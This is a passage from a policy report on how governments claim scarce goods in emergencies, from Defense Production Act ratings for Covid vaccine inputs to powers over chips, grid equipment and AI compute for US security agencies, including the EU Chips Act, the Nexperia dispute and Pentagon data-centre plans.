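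Once all six companies had a DO rating, it no longer determined which of them got a scarce filter or chemical, so military officers decided instead. The head of MilliporeSigma, a major supplier, described near-daily contact with "colonels and majors" about who should get what. They had to choose before regulators knew which vaccines to authorise. Some of the effort was wasted. A single plant in the programme produced roughly 300 million Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca doses that reportedly had to be destroyed because of contamination or expiry. Backing several vaccines was sensible when nobody knew which would succeed, but it meant giving priority to some that Americans never used.

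### The Tepezza shortage

Catalent, a contract manufacturer, filled vials for Covid-19 vaccines at its Indiana plants. It also filled vials of Tepezza, then the only approved drug for thyroid eye disease, which can threaten sight. In December 2020 Catalent cancelled production slots it had guaranteed by contract to Tepezza's owner, Horizon Therapeutics. Horizon blamed an order from Operation Warp Speed. Bown traces the cancellation to a priority rating that a vaccine company had passed down to Catalent, and S&P Global (2021) identifies the vaccine as Moderna's.

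About 2,000 patients may have gone without Tepezza for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. The shortage also forced Horizon to postpone studies of the drug for other conditions, according to Bloomberg's *Horizon Falls as U.S. Vaccine Production Crunch Hits Drug Supply* (2020). Supplies returned in April 2021. Eyewire's *Horizon Therapeutics to Resupply Market With Tepezza* (2021) reports that regulators had by then let Horizon make more vials in each production slot.

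The shortage may have been avoidable. *Applying the Defense Production Act to Pharmaceuticals* (Smith, 2021) cites an investor who thought a few hours in the plant would have met demand for Tepezza. An investor is hardly neutral, and restarting a line for a different drug may take longer than the filling. But the drug had few patients, and Catalent was only one of several companies making Moderna's vaccine, so the estimate isn't absurd.

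If it is even roughly right, it shows a weakness of priority ratings. When a supplier can't meet every deadline, the rated order goes first, even if delaying it by hours would spare another customer a delay of months. Officials can make exceptions, but only if they know about the other customer.

Horizon's case was unusually visible because the company sold $820 million of Tepezza in 2020 and its shares fell by as much as 10% on the news. A small company or a hospital laboratory might have lost its slot unnoticed by outsiders. National Public Radio found in March 2021 that vaccine priorities were causing shortages of some drugs, according to *Invoking Defense Production Act for COVID-19 vaccines causing shortages of some drugs* in Becker's Hospital Review. Bown notes that the number of contracts broken because of the DPA is unknown.

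### Complaints from Indian vaccine makers

Vaccine plants abroad also relied on American materials and equipment. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, which made the AstraZeneca vaccine, accused the Biden administration of an "export embargo" on inputs. The head of Biological E., another Indian company, also complained, and President Macron of France made a similar accusation.

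American suppliers kept exporting vaccine inputs to India, and the US imposed no embargo. But the ratings could have delayed Indian orders, because a supplier short of materials had to serve six American vaccine programmes first. The shortages were worldwide. ABEC, which supplied the Serum Institute with equipment, quoted delivery times of 16 to 18 weeks for the disposable bags that line bioreactors, and said many customers reported waiting 10 to 12 months for bags.

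Bown and Bollyky (2021) argue that the rated contracts were a response to the shortages and didn't cause them. That is fair for the shortage as a whole, but a rating can still change which customers it hurts. They also point out that the contracts' secrecy let critics assume the worst. Foreign manufacturers couldn't tell whether a delay came from a rating or from a supplier running out, and those that had missed their own targets had a strong incentive to blame Washington.

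The United States sent some inputs to the Serum Institute that spring, and in June it removed the ratings for the three vaccines it hadn't authorised. The removal may have had little effect, according to FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines*. The Serum Institute made 40% more Covid-19 doses in 2021 than all American plants combined, so the ratings didn't cripple it, but they may have delayed doses that people needed in the spring.

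Bown thinks American officials almost certainly allocated inputs badly between countries, because they knew much less about the needs of plants in India and Europe than about those of their own contractors. Officials learned in detail about the companies with priority ratings through their contracts, but not about the companies whose orders had to wait.

### How often agencies use ratings

Agencies placed over 2.5 million priority ratings in fiscal years 2018 to 2024, nearly all for military goods and services, according to *Defense Production Act* (Russell, 2025), from Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The Department of Homeland Security placed about 1,500 ratings, nearly half of them for disaster recovery. In the same period, the government issued one allocation order, which controlled the distribution of protective equipment and other medical supplies from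 April 2020 to June 2021.

The total is a rough Defense Department estimate based on the number of prime contracts it awarded, meaning those it signed directly with a supplier. It leaves out the orders those suppliers then placed further down the supply chain, so the actual number of rated purchases is probably much higher.

GAO also found that agencies had trouble tracking their rated contracts during the pandemic. In July 2021, more than a year after the emergency began, the White House budget office set up a way to collect data on the Covid-19 awards. Some officials and companies also didn't understand that they had to pass ratings on to suppliers. Suppliers therefore probably treated some rated orders as unrated, which makes it even harder to estimate how much ratings displace other orders.

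### The dispute over costs and benefits

Supporters of priority ratings point to emergencies in which delays kill people. HHS credits its ratings with helping to prevent bottlenecks that would have halted production. In 2007 the Defense Secretary gave a DX rating to vehicles that protected American troops in Iraq from roadside bombs (Schadlow 2025, *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*). Ratings also help when the market can't easily adjust. GAO found that during the materials shortages of the 1970s, government contractors on non-defence programmes couldn't place orders, while defence contractors with ratings suffered less.

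Supporters also have an argument from economic theory. A vaccinated person protects other people too, so private buyers tend to pay less for vaccines than the vaccines are worth to society. That is a good reason for a government to step in, but it doesn't explain why the government should use a rating when it could pay more.

Critics argue that ratings hide the harm they cause. The federal budget included the vaccine contracts but not the four months that Tepezza patients went without treatment. If the government had needed to buy Catalent's slots from Horizon, it would have learned how much Horizon valued them. It might then have bought most of them and left a few. Negotiations take time, though, and Horizon could have held out for a very high price.

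Bown argues that ratings may also have given suppliers of vaccine inputs less reason to build new capacity, because they couldn't charge rated customers extra. Suppliers could in principle have raised prices for everyone, but demand was likely to fall when the pandemic ended. Bown doesn't estimate the size of the effect.

Another worry is that a president will use the law to cover up bad policy. In 2001, Republican senator Phil Gramm called the DPA the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" after the government used it to keep natural gas flowing to California. Schadlow agrees with critics who said California's own mistakes caused its energy crisis.

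The case for ratings is strong when the emergency is short and the benefit is large and obvious, as with the early vaccine programme. It is weaker when a claim lasts for years. Most of the 2.5 million ratings probably went to suppliers with spare capacity and displaced very little, but this is a guess. Schadlow found no comprehensive assessment of the DPA's effect on the defence industry, let alone on the customers it displaced.

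### What carries over to accelerators

Cloud companies, like Catalent, sell time on scarce equipment to many customers and promise capacity in advance, so an AI company could lose a reserved cluster much as Horizon lost its slots. If another provider had a large cluster free, the AI company could move more easily than Horizon could. It would need no permission to run its model on another provider's chips, whereas Horizon needed regulators' approval to change how it made its drug.

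Compute is also easier to share than a production line. A cloud company can set aside a few machines for a small customer without stopping a large government job, so an exception like the one that might have spared Tepezza patients would disrupt the priority work less. Some of the displacement would also be visible in rental prices, because customers who lost their machines would bid for others. Production slots at Catalent had no such public price.

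Delay, however, is likely to hurt an AI company more than it hurt Eastern. An airliner that arrived 80 days late was still about as useful, because it could fly for decades. An accelerator becomes outdated as newer chips come out, and a rival may train a better model while the buyer waits.

Rating inflation could easily return. If the Defense Department, the Energy Department and their AI contractors all placed DO orders for the same chips, the rating would no longer determine whose order came first. Officials would then have to decide, perhaps by telephone, as they did with aircraft in 1966 and vaccine inputs in 2021. Under the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, a cloud company that gave in to such a call would have a good defence against claims from its other customers. That defence might not succeed, because the decision rested partly on the wording of Douglas's contracts and courts in other circuits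 don't have to follow it.

Fixed quotas for accelerators would be harder to run than quotas for steel. The wartime Board could give orders to American mills, but much of the packaging and memory that limits chip production is in Taiwan and South Korea. A quota counted in chips would also need constant revision as new models arrived, whereas a ton of carbon steel stayed useful for years. Even with only three metals to allocate, the Board took eight months after announcing its quotas to put them fully into operation, and by then the worst of the shortage had passed.

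The benefits of a priority order for compute would also be harder to judge than those of an order for vaccines. Anyone could count the vaccine doses and compare them with the number of patients who missed their treatment, but if a security agency takes a cluster for classified work, the customers who lose it may never learn how the government used it.

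## Emergency powers over semiconductors and electrical equipment

Governments have intervened in several shortages of chips and power equipment since 2021, but seldom with the rated orders that the United States used for aircraft and vaccines. Instead, they have demanded data, frozen a chipmaker's decisions and offered money for new plants. Chinese officials have reportedly steered a foundry's output towards one company. These cases are close precedents for a claim on AI compute because accelerators come from the same industry and need the same electrical equipment.

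### The 2021 request for chip data

A shortage of chips idled American car plants in 2021. The Commerce Department spent months asking companies how they divided up their supply, but many refused to hand over business data. In September the department sent out a voluntary questionnaire, due within 45 days, to find bottlenecks and any buyers who were hoarding chips. According to BNN Bloomberg (2021), Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned the industry that she might use the Defense Production Act or other tools if companies didn't respond.

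Raimondo was threatening to force companies to answer questions, not to deliver chips. Giving priority to carmakers' orders would have been much harder, because ordinary cars are not a defence programme and an American priority rating has no legal force at the Taiwanese plants that made many of the missing chips.

The U.S. Department of Commerce received more than 150 responses, including from nearly every major chipmaker. Buyers' median demand was as much as 17% higher than in 2019, and supply had not kept up. In its press release on the results, *Commerce Semiconductor Data Confirms Urgent Need*, the department also said existing plants were running at maximum capacity. It used the findings to press Congress for $52 billion in chip funding.

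If the plants really were full, more capacity was the right request, because moving carmakers to the front would only have taken chips from other buyers, such as makers of medical devices. It is harder to judge whether Raimondo's threat worked. Some companies may have feared the DPA, but chipmakers also stood to gain from a subsidy that their answers would help justify.

Defence contractors almost certainly place rated orders for chips, but the government's estimate of rated orders leaves out what contractors buy from their own suppliers. It is therefore unknown how many rated chip orders there were or how many other customers they delayed. The military buys a small share of the world's chips, so rated orders probably displaced few others overall.

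### The GAIN AI Act

In 2025 a bipartisan group of senators proposed the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers, private as well as government, a priority claim on AI chips. According to Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*, a chipmaker applying for an export licence would have had to certify that it had offered the chips to American buyers first and had no backlog of American requests.

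Under the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia would have had to advertise its accelerators to American buyers before selling them to a company in China, and the American buyers could have taken the whole order. Nvidia also couldn't have offered the Chinese company a better price than it offered at home. The rule would have covered sales to about two dozen "countries of concern", according to Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence*.

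Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* points out that the bill was not an export ban, because chipmakers could still export whatever Americans didn't want. That is true when supply is plentiful. In a shortage, the condition about backlogs would have mattered more than the offer, because a chipmaker whose American customers were already waiting couldn't have signed the certificate and so couldn't have exported the chip. In a market like that of late 2026, the bill would have come close to a ban on exporting any chip model that Americans wanted.

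The bill also wouldn't have decided which Americans got the chips. A university could have answered the public notice, but so could Microsoft or Meta, and the university would have had no discount or reserved share. The most likely buyers were the large cloud companies, which already own most of the world's AI compute.

Opponents questioned whether American buyers were short of chips. Brookings argued that the bill would undermine the global market for American chips. David Sacks, the White House's lead adviser on AI, urged senators to remove the measure, according to Mintz's *White House Pushes Back on Microchip Export Restrictions* (2025).

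The Senate passed the bill on 9 October 2025 as part of its annual defence bill, but the House version left it out. By December, two people familiar with the talks expected the final text to omit it too, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips* (2025). Lawfare reports that Congress dropped it after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. A later proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would give Congress oversight of chip exports rather than give American customers priority.

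### Priority orders in the European Union

The European Union's Chips Act, Regulation (EU) 2023/1781, includes a version of the rated order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can require certain companies to accept an order and fill it before others, but only after the Council, in which national governments vote, has activated a "crisis stage".

A crisis has to meet two conditions, which the law firm Freshfields sets out in *When Chips Run Short* (2026). Serious disruptions must be causing significant shortages of chips or the materials for them. Those shortages must also prevent critical sectors from getting, repairing or maintaining essential products, with serious effects on society, the economy and security. These sectors include energy, transport, health, digital infrastructure and defence, but not car manufacturing.

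The Commission must have "concrete and reliable evidence" before it proposes a crisis stage, and the Council then decides by qualified majority. This is a much higher bar than in the United States, where the Defense Department can give a purchase a priority rating without any emergency. An American rating usually supports a government programme, whereas a European priority order serves users in a critical sector and their suppliers, if they couldn't avert the shortage themselves.

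According to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026), the EU had not used these powers by the end of November 2025, because the Council had never activated a crisis stage. The Commission also wasn't ready to issue a priority order, since it hadn't adopted the practical rules for one and the plants that would have to obey won't be operating until 2028. Only four projects had the status that exposes a plant to these orders, two in Germany and one each in Austria and Italy.

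In June 2026 the Commission published a replacement, its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), usually called Chips Act 2.0. The proposal keeps the definition of a crisis almost word for word but would extend priority orders beyond chip factories to some companies that make equipment and materials, package chips or do certain kinds of design work. It would cover those that have a special status under the Act or accepted the duty in return for public money.

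A company that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to 1.5% of its daily turnover for each working day. For a firm with a turnover of €40 million a day, the maximum would be €600,000 a day, far more than the $10,000 maximum fine under the DPA. The Commission would have to hear the company first, and couldn't issue an order that was technically impossible to fill or that threatened the survival of the business. Other customers couldn't claim damages for delays that the order caused.

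The proposal would also create an industry-run platform with data on the chip supply chain. Companies with the special status would have to participate, and others could choose to. Before a crisis, officials would then have some of the information that Commerce had to request by questionnaire during one in 2021.

According to the European Parliament's *Review of the European Chips Act (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026), Parliament's industry committee now has the proposal, and the EU institutions aim to adopt it in the second quarter of 2027.

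Even the expanded powers would do little to help a European AI company get accelerators. The EU makes less than 10% of the world's chips and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones. Freshfields suggests that a severe disruption at the manufacturer that makes about 90% of advanced chips could arguably meet the test for a crisis. A priority order couldn't replace those chips, because no European plant could make them.

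### The Netherlands and Nexperia

The Dutch government took a more direct step in 2025. Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by China's Wingtech Technology, makes simple, inexpensive chips for cars and consumer electronics. On 30 September the economy minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order to the company under the Goods Availability Act, the first use of that law since 1952.

The Dutch government suspected Nexperia's chief executive of improperly moving money, technology and product assets to a foreign entity (Government of the Netherlands, *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act (Wbg), 6th of November 2025*, 2025). It feared that Europe would be unable to get Nexperia's products in an emergency. The order prohibited changes to the company's assets, intellectual property, activities or staff for a year (Taylor Wessing, 2025). The minister could also block or reverse company decisions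 (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025).

The order was meant to keep capacity in Europe in case a government needed it. It didn't change any customer's priority, and it allowed normal production to continue. In a separate case brought by members of Nexperia's board, an Amsterdam court suspended the chief executive and placed nearly all the company's shares with a trustee.

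China responded on 4 October by blocking exports of finished products from Nexperia's Chinese sites, as Saha (2025) reported in *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia*. Nexperia relied on Chinese plants to assemble, test and package chips from the wafers it produced in Europe. Its Dongguan plant had handled about 70% of its shipments, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). The European factories could still make wafers, but Nexperia's customers could not get most of the finished chips.

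The standoff lasted about six weeks and threatened to halt car production in several countries, according to TechRepublic's *Netherlands Pauses Move to Seize Chinese-Owned Chipmaker Nexperia* (2025). The EU didn't activate its crisis stage. Instead, the Commission formed a task force with experts from eight countries, because coordinating all 27 member states would have been too slow. A priority order would have helped little, because the missing production step was in China.

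Supplies began to recover after China and the United States reached a trade deal. Bermingham reported in *EU says 'worst-case scenario avoided'* that the European Commission had announced that China had restored a "partial flow" of chips and that Europe had avoided the worst case. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November and described China's measures as "a show of goodwill" in the Government of the Netherlands' *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025).

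The company remained split after the suspension. The court's ruling remained in force, and the Dutch side stopped sending wafers to the Chinese side. Wingtech lost 406 million yuan in the first half of 2026, compared with a profit of 474 million a year earlier, according to Global Times' *China's Wingtech posts H1 loss amid Dutch restrictions on Nexperia* (2026). The Chinese operations have since looked for wafers elsewhere and resumed work in Dongguan.

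The Dutch company suffered too, losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries and recording $1.18 billion in one-off losses, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Its 2025 revenue held steady at $2.04 billion. TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026) reports the interim chief executive as saying that the two sides could still reunite and that the Dutch business has gained orders from customers who want a supply chain outside China.

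The Dutch order was one of several causes of the shortage. The court acted at about the same time, and Nexperia was seeking an exemption from a new American rule that extended export restrictions to companies owned by blacklisted firms. The Martens Centre's *Strategic Autonomy Requires a Strategic Partner* (2026) traces the crisis to decades in which European buyers chose suppliers on cost and gave too little weight to geopolitical risk. That helps explain why carmakers had no ready alternative, but China still chose to stop the exports. The Dutch order was meant to protect Europe's chip supply, but it helped set off a dispute that interrupted that supply. The government seems to have had no quick way to replace the chip packaging done in China.

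### Who gets China's domestic AI chips

By November 2025, the Chinese government had reportedly gone further and begun to intervene in how Semiconductor Manufacturing International (SMIC), China's largest contract chipmaker, distributed its output. Officials were trying to put Huawei's needs first, according to *America's semiconductor restrictions are biting in China* (Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan, 2025). China is short of advanced chips because the United States restricts exports of accelerators and of the machines to make them.

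This resembles an American allocation order, but the evidence for it is weaker. The original report, in the *Wall Street Journal*, relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly Rations Output as China Faces Widening AI Chip Crunch* (2025) and Tom's Hardware's *China officials overseeing allocation of high-end AI chips, prioritizing homegrown options* repeat its claim, so they don't confirm it independently. It is also unclear whether officials issued a formal order, what share of SMIC's output they set aside or how long the arrangement was meant to last.

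The claim is still plausible. The government has an obvious interest in Huawei, whose Ascend chips are the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. It has also increased demand for these chips by barring state-funded data centres from using foreign AI chips. Those data centres can't turn to Nvidia when Huawei runs short, so the government has good reason to care how SMIC allocates its capacity.

If the report is right, other Chinese chip designers would have to wait behind Huawei for production at SMIC. Alibaba and Baidu have been moving work to chips of their own design, and any they make at SMIC would be delayed. Companies facing delays have some alternatives, though these are expensive or legally risky. Some Chinese developers have rewritten their code for Huawei's chips, trained models through overseas subsidiaries or bought second-hand Nvidia accelerators.

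Priority at SMIC may also bring Huawei fewer extra accelerators than the government hopes. Epoch AI identifies high-bandwidth memory as the main bottleneck in Huawei's production, and SMIC doesn't make it. Once Huawei has enough logic dies to match its memory supply, any more would sit unused while other designers went without. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, so China would have a severe shortage even if it allocated its own chips perfectly.

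### Transformers, power plants and the April 2026 determinations

The electrical equipment that data centres need is scarce too. An industry representative told Utility Dive that the wait for distribution transformers in April 2026 was a year or more, about twice the historical norm. Demand for this equipment is likely to keep rising. The body that oversees the reliability of the North American grid expects summer peak electricity demand to grow by 224 gigawatts over ten years, and new data centres account for much of the increase in electricity use.

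On 20 April President Trump issued five determinations under section 303 of the DPA, which is part of Title III. They covered grid equipment, coal and coal-fired power plants, natural gas, petroleum, and large-scale energy infrastructure. The grid equipment determination includes transformers, transmission lines, circuit breakers, substations and the special steel in transformer cores. One stated reason for the coal determination is the energy needs of AI.

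These determinations allow the Energy Department to spend money. Each finds that the goods are essential to national defence, that industry can't provide them in time by itself and that section 303 is the best way to get them. Foley & Lardner's *Defense Production Act Determinations Could Reshape Domestic Energy and Infrastructure Strategy* notes that they don't directly affect companies or require them to do anything.

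Their effect depends on how much money the department gets. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play* points to what remains of a $1 billion appropriation for DPA work, some of which the government may already have committed to a minerals company. An analyst at the Center for Biological Diversity, an environmental group, put the remaining DPA money for fiscal 2026 at about $323 million. The Defense Department has requested $30.4 billion for DPA work in general for 2027, but $30 billion of that depends on a separate budget bill.

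The determinations also compete with one another. Tyson Slocum of Public Citizen, a consumer group, expects the administration to favour gas and petroleum over the grid, but the manufacturers' association called the announcement "a step in the right direction". President Biden issued a similar determination for transformers in June 2022, and the long waits in 2026 suggest that such determinations achieve little without funding.

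Title III money could still displace customers temporarily. If the Energy Department promised to buy a large part of a transformer factory's output, a data centre that wanted the same transformers would have to wait until the factory expanded. The wait should be shorter than under a compulsory order, because the purchase would be meant to pay for that expansion. Foley & Lardner advises companies to check how their contracts would divide supply if this happened.

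The stronger power is the Title I authority over energy supplies that the Energy Department gained in March 2026. The Federation of American Scientists notes that the government can use Title I to put domestic customers, as well as federal ones, ahead of foreign buyers. The March order itself didn't prioritize any purchase.

A data centre could gain or lose from this power, which exists to maximise domestic energy supply. That purpose fits a transformer for a power plant much better than one for a data centre, which only consumes electricity. A developer waiting for a substation could therefore have to wait behind a utility with a priority order. But a developer that built its own gas plant might be able to argue that the plant's equipment deserved priority too. The department would then have to decide whether electricity for a single company's accelerators counts as domestic energy supply.

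Governments can also claim electricity. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the Energy Secretary order emergency changes to how power plants and grids operate. The Energy Department used it during a winter storm in January 2026 to let grid operators call on backup generators at data centres. In Texas, Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law, lets the grid operator require large new users, including data centres, to cut demand or switch to backup generators when it would otherwise have to black out other customers.

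Such orders usually last hours or days, so they displace far less compute than a rated order for chips. A company training a model can save its progress and resume when power returns, as long as it gets some warning. Users of a finished model would notice sooner, unless the company could move their requests to another site or run on its own generators.

### Where each government's orders reach

A government's claim on an accelerator depends heavily on where it is at the time. An Nvidia chip on its way to a data centre in Texas, for example, may have a logic die from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from SK Hynix in South Korea.

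| Step | Government whose orders bind there | What the United States can do |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC makes the logic die in Taiwan | Taiwan | Ask Taiwan or TSMC for help |
| SK Hynix makes the memory in South Korea | South Korea | Ask for priority for defence orders under an informal agreement |
| TSMC packages the chip in Taiwan | Taiwan | Ask Taiwan or TSMC for help |
| Nvidia sells the chip from the United States | United States | Put one of Nvidia's customers ahead of the others |
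| A server maker installs the chip | The country where the factory is | Compel the maker, if it is in the United States |
| A cloud company runs the chip in Texas | United States, and Texas for some power rules | Claim the machine, the electrical equipment or the power |

A rated order from the US government to Nvidia can redirect chips that TSMC is still making overseas. If TSMC made the dies at its plant in Arizona instead, a US order would bind TSMC there as well.

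Taiwan and South Korea have a different kind of power, because either could hold up finished accelerators by stopping exports of one component, as China held up Nexperia's chips by stopping exports from packaging plants in China. Both would have strong reasons not to, since their chipmakers depend on American customers and both countries rely on the United States for defence. China had fewer such reasons for restraint in its dispute with the Netherlands.

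The EU can't compel any of the companies in the table to deliver the chip from a factory in Europe. Its main influence is earlier in the supply chain, where the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. Those machines don't seem to count as "crisis-relevant products" under Chips Act 2.0, a category that covers chips, intermediate products and materials. The Dutch government might be able to use the Goods Availability Act on ASML, as it did on Nexperia, but that would interfere with future chip production and wouldn't release any accelerators already in the queue.

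A government can also put pressure on a foreign owner without controlling its factories. In November 2026 the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw certain claims in Chinese litigation and set penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech announced an appeal and insisted that the ruling has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The penalties put pressure on Wingtech only to the extent that it values its Dutch business or other assets that Dutch creditors can reach.

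American AI companies could face the same problem with accelerators they install abroad. The US government can give orders to the American owner, but the host government controls the building, the power supply and the people on site. If both governments claimed the same machines, the host could take possession first and leave the owner to argue about compensation.

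## How security agencies get compute ahead of others

American security agencies seem to get most of their accelerators through ordinary contracts. They rent machines on clouds built for classified data and buy others outright. Some of these contracts probably carry a DO rating, as defence contracts usually do, but no agency is publicly known to have used a rating to delay an AI company's chips. The government also wants the right to move ahead of a cloud company's other customers in an emergency, but it is unclear whether any company has agreed to that.

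### The Action Plan's priority clause

In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the Defense Department to seek agreements with cloud companies and other operators of computing infrastructure. The agreements would "codify priority access to computing resources in the event of a national emergency" to prepare the department for a "significant conflict", according to the passage quoted in DefenseScoop's *Trump eyes new Pentagon-led ‘proving ground’ in much-anticipated AI action plan* (2025).

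Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts* (2025) overstated the plan's effect when it reported that the plan "grants" the department this access. The plan recommends policies to federal agencies and doesn't bind companies, so a cloud company has no obligation to the department under the clause until it signs an agreement.

No signed agreement of this kind appears to be public as of early December 2026, so outsiders can't tell whether one exists, what would trigger it, or how many machines the provider would have to hand over.

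The closest public deals are the agreements the department signed in May 2026 to put companies' AI on its classified networks. DW counted seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. DefenseScoop's *DOD planning to address compute ‘bottleneck’ that could hinder AI proliferation* lists eight, because Oracle had joined. Officials describe the deals as a way to bring commercial AI into classified work. The contracts could also contain an emergency clause, but none is publicly known.

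The government has considered a civilian version for longer. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021) was a blueprint for a reserve of computing power. The reserve now has a pilot office. According to NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, the office would arrange access to federal, academic and commercial machines before a crisis. Officials rehearsed two crises in August 2024, partly to find out what discouraged agencies from taking part (Cohen and Patel, 2024, *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report*). NITRD still describes the office's job as envisioning a "pathway" to rapid access, so the reserve is probably some way from providing access to any machines.

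In August 2026 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington think tank, urged the department to set up its own Strategic Compute Reserve. SCSP follows military AI closely and would have had little reason to propose this if it knew of a working agreement with the cloud companies.

### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets policy on AI for the military and the intelligence services. In it, he orders officials to write a roadmap that gives every national security agency "adequate access to advanced computing resources". The roadmap was due within 90 days, in early September. It should include new high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI, if Congress provides the money.

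The memorandum's public text gives agencies no priority claim on privately owned compute. An agency could get "adequate" access by buying more machines, without displacing other users. The memorandum also says that no company should be able to switch off an AI system the military depends on, but this concerns control of a system already in use and doesn't entitle an agency to more chips.

The president also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days. The annex could contain a rule on priority, so the public text alone doesn't show whether the White House has dropped the Action Plan's idea.

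### Classified commercial clouds

A classified cloud is a group of data centres that a company runs on networks cut off from the public internet, under security rules that allow secret data. The largest announced expansion is by AWS and Nvidia. *AWS, NVIDIA to Deploy 2M GPUs, Build Federal AI Factories* (Edwards, 2026) reports that they plan to install 100,000 GPUs for federal and national security work. The GPUs would support work at or above Impact Level 6, the Defense Department's category for secret data.

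The same partnership will add 2 million GPUs across AWS in 2027 and 2028, so the federal GPUs equal about 5% of that expansion. They won't cut off any existing customer, but AWS could otherwise have rented them to companies. Because the networks are separate, commercial customers also can't use the federal GPUs when agencies leave them idle.

Other providers have published less about their capacity. Oracle has 10 cloud regions (groups of data centres in one area) dedicated to the US government, but the number of regions is a poor guide to the number of accelerators. CoreWeave said in July 2026 that it would install its AI cloud inside the sealed rooms where agencies keep classified intelligence (The Next Web, 2026).

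The Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, signs large technology contracts, but much of the money pays for things other than compute. It announced a $9.7 billion agreement for Microsoft software and cloud subscriptions. Its *In the News* page lists another agreement, with Oracle in July 2026, worth nearly $7 billion over up to ten years. Both are ordinary purchases that combine many products, so their value doesn't show how many accelerators the department can use.

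The Philadelphia think tank FPRI (2025) points out that the department's main cloud programme, the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, relies on the same commercial power and server networks as industry. A shortage of power transformers or electricity would therefore affect military users too.

Nvidia's national security programme of 30 November 2026 is mainly about complying with export controls. Nvidia says it supports "first and best access" to American chips for customers in the United States and allied countries, which covers banks and startups as much as intelligence agencies. The company is also setting up a team to work with the intelligence community, but it doesn't promise that community chips ahead of other American buyers.

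### Government-owned machines

The Defense Department wants to own much more of its compute. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requests $46.0 billion for "Sovereign AI Infrastructure" and describes the department as currently buying "fragmented, disconnected" GPU clusters as needs arise. DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* reports that the department wants $29.5 billion for the AI Arsenal, a programme within this effort, to pay for secure data centres and their first GPUs. The $29.5 billion is probably part of the $46.0 billion.

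The department's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described three sizes of site to Congress in May. National centres of at least 100 megawatts would train large models on classified data. Regional centres of at least 10 megawatts would adapt models for particular commands, for instance to recognise local dialects in intercepted speech. Mobile units of up to 1 megawatt would go to ships, trucks and troops in the field. Stanley adds in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that the department will use industry's existing capacity while it builds its own, because new infrastructure takes three to five years.

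Congress might not fund the plan. The whole $46.0 billion depends on a $350 billion defence package that the administration hoped to pass through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate approve budget measures by a simple majority. For the account that would buy most of the equipment, the Department of War's *FY 2027 President's Budget* (2026) lists $30.5 billion from the package and only $0.2 billion of regular funding.

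*The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* (Lackey, 2026) reports that senior Republicans already doubted the package by the summer. Lackey's company sells AI planning software to the military and wants Congress to fund such software, but later events support him on this point. *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026) quotes Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, as saying in November that the $350 billion bill is "not going to happen". Senators have proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the requests into the regular budget, but their priorities are missile defence, drones and munitions.

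The Army is getting data centres built without paying for them by leasing land on its bases to developers, who raise the money. According to DefenseScoop, it picked companies for sites at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah in March 2026. *US Army Declares Plan to Build Private AI Data Centers* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that in November the Army offered land at nine bases to developers who would also build power generation.

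These are commercial data centres, and it is unclear how much of their compute the Army will be able to use. As landlord, the Army could ask for reserved capacity as part of the rent. If it doesn't, it gains income, and perhaps electricity, but no better claim on the accelerators than any other customer. *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan* (Picon, 2026) reports that the House has added a demand for scrutiny of data centres on bases to its defence spending bill.

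The Energy Department, by contrast, already runs large supercomputers, some for nuclear weapons work and others that outside scientists can apply to use. In the June memorandum, the president told the energy secretary to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission, the department's programme for applying AI to research. The memorandum doesn't divide machine time between weapons, science and outside users.

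The Energy Department could change that division without a rated order, by giving more hours on its own machines to security work and fewer to outside scientists. This would break no contract with the scientists, and it might appear only as a lower acceptance rate for their proposals.

### How much compute security agencies have

No public total exists for the compute that security agencies hold today. The available figures mix machines in use with planned ones, and some providers give no chip count.

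| Channel | Capacity disclosed | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AWS sites for federal and security work | 100,000 GPUs | Planned |
| Oracle's government cloud | 10 regions | In use |
| CoreWeave in classified facilities | None | Announced in July 2026 |
| AI Arsenal national centres | At least 100 megawatts each | Most funding in doubt |
| AI Arsenal regional centres | At least 10 megawatts each | Most funding in doubt |
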